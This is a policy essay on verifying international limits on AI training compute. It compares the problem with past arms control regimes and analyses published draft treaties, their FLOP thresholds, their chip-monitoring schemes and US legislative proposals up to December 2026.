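Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given job and outsiders can't tell which chip did it. Spies might sometimes find out, but a government that publishes their evidence may reveal how they got it. The Verifier therefore needs the Prover's cooperation and monitoring equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Engineers could plausibly build that equipment, so the rating changes from "no" to "yes".

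For AI-enabled weapons, better equipment would help less. Harack and colleagues consider three things a state might try to prove:

- The AI can't fire the weapon. Inspectors would have to study the hardware, and would learn about much more than the AI. The owner could also have a distant computer send the order to fire, although an enemy might jam the signal.
- The device has too little computing power, memory or electricity to act without human control. This would show a rival exactly where the weapon is weak.
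- The device contains only an approved model. Besides the problem of later software updates, inspectors would probably need physical access to the device, and someone might steal the model.

These problems are partly technical, but the larger obstacle is that armed forces don't want rivals to learn how their weapons work. International talks have moved towards softer measures, such as keeping weapons under a responsible chain of human command. States generally check their own compliance against their own interpretation of the rules, and outsiders see very little of this.

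### Why rivals refuse inspections that would help them both

An inspection that proves compliance may also show a rival how to win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They argue that a state could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help a rival in a war. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why states sign so few arms agreements.

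In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival watches. Leaving out a factor that discounts future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain minus k.

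Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs only a 17 per cent chance of detecting it, but if the chance of success is 30 per cent, the rival needs a 79 per cent chance. Fast projects therefore need much closer monitoring. A state with enough hidden chips could finish a large training run in weeks, whereas a battleship took years to build.

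The second condition is that monitoring must not give the rival so much military information that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If the first state could safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance of detection, it could reach an agreement in the slow case but not in the fast one. If monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, then in the model the two sides can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat.

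Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that concealed his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the office also organised his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war, though nobody can test that claim directly.

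Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties limiting large warships. The treaties included no inspections, because spies could watch the ships being built in open yards. The powers reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, so each side would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. The most useful example for AI is the INF Treaty, from the Cold War.

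### How five earlier targets compare

The table applies the same three tests to five earlier targets of arms control and to AI computing.

| Target | Can inspectors count it? | Does its form reveal its use? | What else might inspectors learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF missiles | Yes, with access to sites | Mostly, though one permitted missile looked like a banned one | Details of other missiles and factories |
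| Nuclear material | Yes, by type and quantity | Often not, because the same plants can serve reactors and bombs | Mostly nuclear secrets |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles yes, all relevant chemicals no | Often not | The chemical industry's trade secrets |
| Biological weapons | Hardly, because microbes are tiny and multiply | Rarely | Drug and biotechnology companies' trade secrets |
| Cyber weapons | No, because code is easy to copy and hide | Rarely | Software flaws and the owner's methods |
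| AI computing | Chips yes, computations only indirectly | No | Models, data and users' requests |

INF missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so the two sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" access to missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked for close inspection of only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. These changes greatly eased the tradeoff between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, although negotiators knew that the Soviet Union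 could still hide some violations.

The sensor was one reason for the treaty. Another was that Soviet leaders had come to believe their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book on the role of domestic politics, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals that expect deception to risk an arms control agreement with intensive monitoring. Even agreements with good verification can break down. The parties have since abandoned the INF Treaty, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the information exchanges and inspections of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

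Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify nuclear material mainly by comparing states' itemised lists of what each facility holds with their own measurements. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states accepted this because nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces or industry. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they were worried only about nuclear technology.

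The Chemical Weapons Convention, like most of the proposed AI agreements, allows challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors have never carried one out under the convention. The right may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well an inspection would work against a government that resisted.

Companies can be as protective of secrets as armies, as the failure to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Defensive research on a disease can look much like work on a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine civilian laboratories closely. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI developers might react the same way to inspectors who asked for their training code.

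Cyber weapons are the hardest of the five to verify. A small team can write one on ordinary computers worth a few hundred dollars and store it in secret. States often can't tell who carried out an attack, so even a ban on using cyber weapons would be hard to enforce. Leading AI models are much easier to monitor because developing them takes large numbers of chips.

Counting AI hardware is therefore similar to counting nuclear material, but inspectors who need to know what the hardware is doing face a problem closer to verifying biological or cyber weapons.

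### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Several researchers and company leaders have suggested an "IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examines 24 individual IAEA tools and what an AI version of each might look like. She rates a database of public information about AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without any government's permission. She gives a low feasibility rating to an inventory of all the hardware in each data centre, because no international body has the power to demand one.

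Even with such a body, an inventory would be less useful for chips than for uranium. Suppose a nuclear store starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should hold 110 kilograms at the end of the year, and if inspectors measure only 107, someone has to explain the missing three. But using a chip doesn't consume it. If a data centre starts and ends the year with 10,000 chips, its inventory balances even if half of them ran a forbidden job all year. Copying a model doesn't leave a gap in the records either.

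Chips can also be put to a new use much faster than a civilian nuclear programme can. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit based on how long the state would need to produce suitable material and turn it into a weapon. An operator can switch chips from answering users' questions to training in seconds, so the only delay is the length of the training run. Since 100,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, inspectors who came once a month and left no monitoring equipment behind could miss the whole run.

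The third difference is the size of the civilian economy that depends on AI chips. Nuclear plants mostly produce electricity and are separate from other businesses. A single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and government departments, all with their own confidential data, and the operator can't pause their work whenever an inspector has a question.

This also makes military exemptions more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend the gap because Iran might never have let inspectors into its bases and the agreement could work without that access. Explosives tests can't produce a bomb without nuclear material, which inspectors were watching elsewhere. A military data centre, however, could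 train a model by itself if it had enough chips, data and electricity.

The IAEA's practice of comparing different kinds of evidence would still be useful. The agency checks states' reports against its own inspections and other sources, such as trade records and news. A Verifier could likewise check chip declarations against site visits and satellite images.

### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences with two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how much else inspectors might discover. They examined 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

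States have usually reached some agreement when only one of these properties was a problem. Warships have many uses but are easy to recognise, so states could rely on their own intelligence. Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside but have few uses, so states could tolerate close inspection. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were both hard to recognise and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

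Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies thought they could recognise nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 1967 treaty that banned them needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Three rounds of talks on such a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

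Long-range rockets, by contrast, became easier to limit by agreement. In 1964 military missiles and civilian space rockets still used similar boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, the space rockets were larger, and the two superpowers agreed on missile limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The explanations are compatible, and both suggest that a technology's place in the scheme can change.

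Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for AI. They expect that the purpose of a military AI system will be hidden in its code, and that AI will spread into so many weapons and products that states will refuse inspections. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, although a state could then respond to a violation only after it had caused harm.

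This forecast fits AI-enabled weapons better than data-centre computing. The 24 technologies in the study are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. The study deliberately excluded technologies that only support other weapons, and AI is largely such a technology, so the cases don't test the forecast directly.

A limit on computing could also avoid part of the problem by treating military and civilian work alike. The Verifier wouldn't need to know whether a large training run was for an army or a search engine if both had to stay under the same threshold. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been much easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles but would have deprived everyone of trucks. A cap on the size of training runs would likewise restrict useful civilian models, and the Verifier would still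 have to tell large training runs from other work.

### Could private checks remove the tradeoff?

Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe didn't consider checks that reveal compliance and almost nothing else, such as automated tests in a trusted data centre. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such checks would let a state safely accept more monitoring. The INF sensor was a similar check for missiles.

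The INF sensor only had to recognise one type of missile as it left one factory. An AI scheme would have to protect models, data and users' requests at many sites against some of the world's best intelligence agencies, and nobody has yet built a complete one. Wasil and colleagues similarly noted in 2024 that the real-world effectiveness of some hardware-based methods was still undetermined, unlike that of methods used for decades in other fields.

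Private checks would also solve only part of the problem, because the prediction that an agreement is always possible when there is no tradeoff depends on two assumptions. The first is that the Verifier could detect all cheating if the Prover opened up enough, but checks on known chips would not detect hidden ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses a proposed secure processor for AI chips, warns that an AI race could continue in secret at data centres without such processors. The second is that the Verifier never accuses an honest state. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, and nobody has measured how often detectors would raise false alarms at real AI sites.

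A third party could run the checks, but each side would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out. Spies got into the Iraqi inspections, and a shared data centre full of secret models would be an even more attractive target for them.

"Insurmountable" is too strong a word for the difficulty of verifying data-centre rules, because better equipment could change both how much inspectors can detect and how much they see by accident. But Harack and colleagues' "yes" for the period after five years is also a forecast, and it depends on equipment that has not yet withstood a determined attack.

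Governments can ease the tradeoff without waiting for that equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where any inspector might see something secret. They also recommend housing AI chips in separate buildings from other power-hungry computers, which would otherwise make power readings much less useful. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would see little beyond what they came to check, which is the building's layout, the machines and the connections between them. But if the data centre were inside a missile base, the inspector could see more secrets on the way to it than inside it.

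## Where do published draft agreements draw the line?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set compute thresholds, while the others concentrate on verification methods and don't specify thresholds. Researchers and campaigners wrote the four drafts with thresholds, and all four aim to stop anyone from building AI too powerful to control. However, the highest threshold for banning training is 1,000 times the lowest.

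### The four drafts

The strictest draft is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text with commentary on most articles. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors training above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. The draft would also restrict some AI research but allow people to keep running existing models.

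*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a three-phase plan. Countries would first pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to protect those laws from rivalry between states, and finally develop a science of controllable AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan bans training above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and requires licences starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. Developers would also need a licence to make a model more capable, however little computation the change took.

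*A Narrow Path* also sets conditions that have nothing to do with compute. Those listed in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) include bans on AI that improves other AI and on AI that can break out of its environment. The critic thought these conditions costly and likely to be unpopular. In reply to a similar complaint, Miotti and colleagues said that the ban on AI improving AI covers only "found systems", which people obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code. This exempts ordinary software, but another reader pointed out that it still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI model, because developers find a model's parameters through optimisation.

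Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, proposes two caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to report the computation of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

Aguirre counts computation more broadly than most rules do. Under the method in his *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and preparing data. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training counts too, so the developer could not evade the cap by keeping the large model private. Discarded trial models don't count. Weak, narrow or passive systems can avoid his strictest liability rules, as can systems whose developers prove them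 safe.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training above a threshold, enforced through limits built into chips, a registry of chips and their users, and controls on exports and production. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as examples of figures that proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal as banning training above 10^25 FLOP, but that figure is better read as an illustration than as the paper's own limit.

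Their more distinctive suggestion is to have an expert panel update the threshold. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Compute would remain the trigger, because tests can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of.

| Draft | Training banned above | Training monitored, licensed or reported above | Computing speed banned above | Chips or speed monitored, licensed or reported above |
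|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | No ban | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Left open | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Left open | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |

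### How many chips is a speed limit?

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100 of them reach 10^17 FLOP/s, 1,000 reach 10^18, 10,000 reach 10^19 and 100,000 reach 10^20. Aguirre likewise equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. As chips improve, a fixed speed limit therefore covers smaller groups of them, and Aguirre concedes that it could one day cover a single processor.

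Satellites can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only if nobody is hiding them. A Verifier would have a good chance of finding a site that broke Aguirre's ban on speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. The ban in *A Narrow Path*, at 10,000 H100s, is at the edge of what satellites can detect, so a state that hid its site carefully might break the ban undetected. Verifying the lower thresholds of 1,000, 100 and 16 H100s depends on chip tracking, with little to back it up except declarations and whistleblowers.

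A low monitoring threshold matters less if the threshold for the ban is far above it. The next table is based on the largest group of chips that each draft leaves outside its monitoring or licensing, running at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation.

| Draft | Largest group outside monitoring or licensing | Time for one group to reach the training ban | Groups needed to reach it in a year, working together |
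|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 5 years | 5 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 790 years | 790 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 79 years | 79 |

Missing a few small sites would hardly matter under the two drafts that set the ban at 10^27 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, however, five hidden groups of 16 chips each could break the ban within a year if they worked together efficiently. A single hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break that ban in about a month.

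According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, only the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues have no measure for finding hidden chips. Aguirre relies instead on chips that need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, and he thinks software updates could add many of the necessary features to existing chips. Scher and colleagues answer that an owner can decline to install the update. Aguirre's method could work well for new chips with the feature built in, but a government with something to hide would leave its old chips unmodified.

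Ansari likewise criticises several international proposals, including Al Ramiah and colleagues', for depending on immature technology. This criticism applies less to Scher and colleagues' proposal because it would begin with inspectors in the building and require any chips they couldn't verify to stay off.

### What would the strictest draft require?

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that ability, so the draft agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Verifier then only has to prove that someone exceeded a limit.

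The text also counts each 8-bit operation in full and each 32-bit operation as two, so developers can't lower their total by using lower-precision numbers. The rules cover any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a job. The rules would therefore cover three ordinary servers in the same building with eight H100s each.

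Governments would have 120 days to list all such groups and bring them into declared buildings. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical staff all the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing before it began. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in about seven hours, or more than 1,200 in a year, so inspectors could have a great deal of paperwork. Each government would also have a veto over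 modest projects in the other's country.

The coalition could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even if that work used more than 10^24 FLOP. Military and intelligence data centres would not be exempt, but they could have more automatic checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The draft would require new chips to be monitored from the factory onwards, and production to halt wherever tracking was impossible.

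Its rules on challenge inspections have a serious weakness. Governments would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. The draft encourages this, but the agencies would struggle to find 16 chips.

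### Why ban training above 10^24 FLOP?

Scher and colleagues use compute only as a proxy for a model's ability and stress that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They argue that the parties should err towards a low limit, because one set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would only be expensive.

The chosen figure is a little below the computation behind some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expected models at 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the methods of that time, and wanted to leave room for those methods to improve before and after the treaty took effect. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

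They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because the parties would then need intrusive checks on its use as well.

For existing models, the ban starts at a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP of further training. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, so the lower threshold is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

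The draft's own arithmetic shows a gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They conclude that unmonitored chips could break the 10^22 limit but not, in practice, the 10^24 ban. At the same speed, however, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could download a powerful model and break the ban on further training in less than three months. The parties could close the gap by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters to eight H100s or fewer, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, but such small clusters would be even harder to find.

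### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues also want to stop the algorithmic progress that weakens any compute threshold over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate they cite, the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The researchers who estimated the yearly decline also estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

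The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to train models outside monitored sites, including across many small ones;
- better methods of making AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

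*Restricted Research*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a broader version of these rules, which covers any improvement to the methods behind leading models that makes them more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues limit their version to "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in computation. This leaves researchers more freedom, but an inspector can't measure whether a gain is "significant" or a saving is "dramatic", and a team may not know how large a gain will be until it has done the research.

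To check that the rules are being followed, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Officials could manage to interview that many, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the largest chip companies employ about a million. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring an unusual approach on ordinary computers could escape notice.

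Such limits have precedents, but none is very close. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovers it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1975 biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and a similar programme might help AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty.

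### Are the limits too low?

Developers have already trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, which critics can cite against a limit that low. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 16 H100s would need more than 2,000 years to match it. Scher and colleagues answer that past experience at a given level is a poor guide to the future because methods improve. The strong Claude models of 2026 that took less than 10^26 FLOP support this answer, and also suggest that the two bans at 10^27 FLOP would restrict very little at first. But these models don't show that danger begins anywhere near 10^24 FLOP, and even a limit there would fail if someone could build superintelligence with less.

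MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats the thresholds as negotiable. Under the treaty text, the head of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

A more practical objection is that nobody could enforce such a low limit. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that they chose 16 partly because even lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. They reply that a government can search its own territory in ways a foreign satellite can't. It can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police. These powers would work against companies and individuals but wouldn't help much against the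 government itself, and Scher and colleagues accept that a state could deliberately undermine its own search.

The drafters considered easier versions. Tracking only new chips would leave too many old ones outside the treaty. Declarations could instead be staged, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents reporting within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit the Verifier's growing abilities, but it would also give a cheat more time to hide chips. The parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty accepted a similar limit on coverage when they left out underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect.

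The draft can also look too lenient, because it lets data centres keep running. A state with a million H100-equivalents could expel the inspectors and perform 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. If the parties had instead dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the benefits of existing AI and trust that other governments would react in time. A month is very short for diplomacy or sanctions, so their approach depends on governments being willing to use harsher measures, which the parties would have to agree on beforehand.

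The draft's treatment of existing models is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence, so the treaty could concentrate on training. AI now does more of the research toward superintelligence, so by the draft's own reasoning the parties would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be.

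Some critics fear that a government able to track chips, training and researchers would use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit the risk and suggest limiting it through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states. Their main reply is that a company or government with a superintelligence would be far more dangerous to freedom. This is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely without a treaty, since anyone who doubts that would see little to justify the new surveillance.

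### What had governments accepted or debated by December 2026?

None of the government measures below comes close to these drafts. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) covers a broad range of things states might want to verify, including training runs, safety tests, uses of models, and the size and speed of computing resources. In the United States, most of the debate has been about rules for American companies.

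State laws already cover some of the largest models. California's SB 53, for instance, applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, 100 times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It requires the developers of these models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it doesn't limit the size of training runs. Foreign governments can read the plans, but the law gives them no way to check the computation used to train a model.

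The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that by June 2026 the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act. In the same week, an AI developer proposed turning state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then barring states from adding their own. It also proposed that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate leading models and measure how far AI was improving itself. These evaluations would inform only American officials.

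The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives other governments no right to inspect chips or demand records. China would have to trust that the accord was being followed or rely on its own intelligence gathering.

In December 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, which could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and all would leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in what else they cover:

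| Proposal | What is in scope | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | Only from what the regulator published |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Release of advanced models, which would need approval | It could see which models were released, but not what companies used privately |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers' work, with government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Not without access to the evaluators' findings |

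The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the inspections a treaty would need. Its evaluators would work for the American government, but they would gain experience of checking a developer from inside, and the government could later offer to share some of their findings with a rival. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Its limits would apply to a model's capability, which is difficult to measure.

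Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that international proposals for controlling compute were still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". The two governments have found it easier to agree on narrower matters. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers one military use and places no limit on chips, training or data centres. To verify it, each side would have to examine the other's nuclear command systems, which both would be extremely reluctant to show a foreign inspector.
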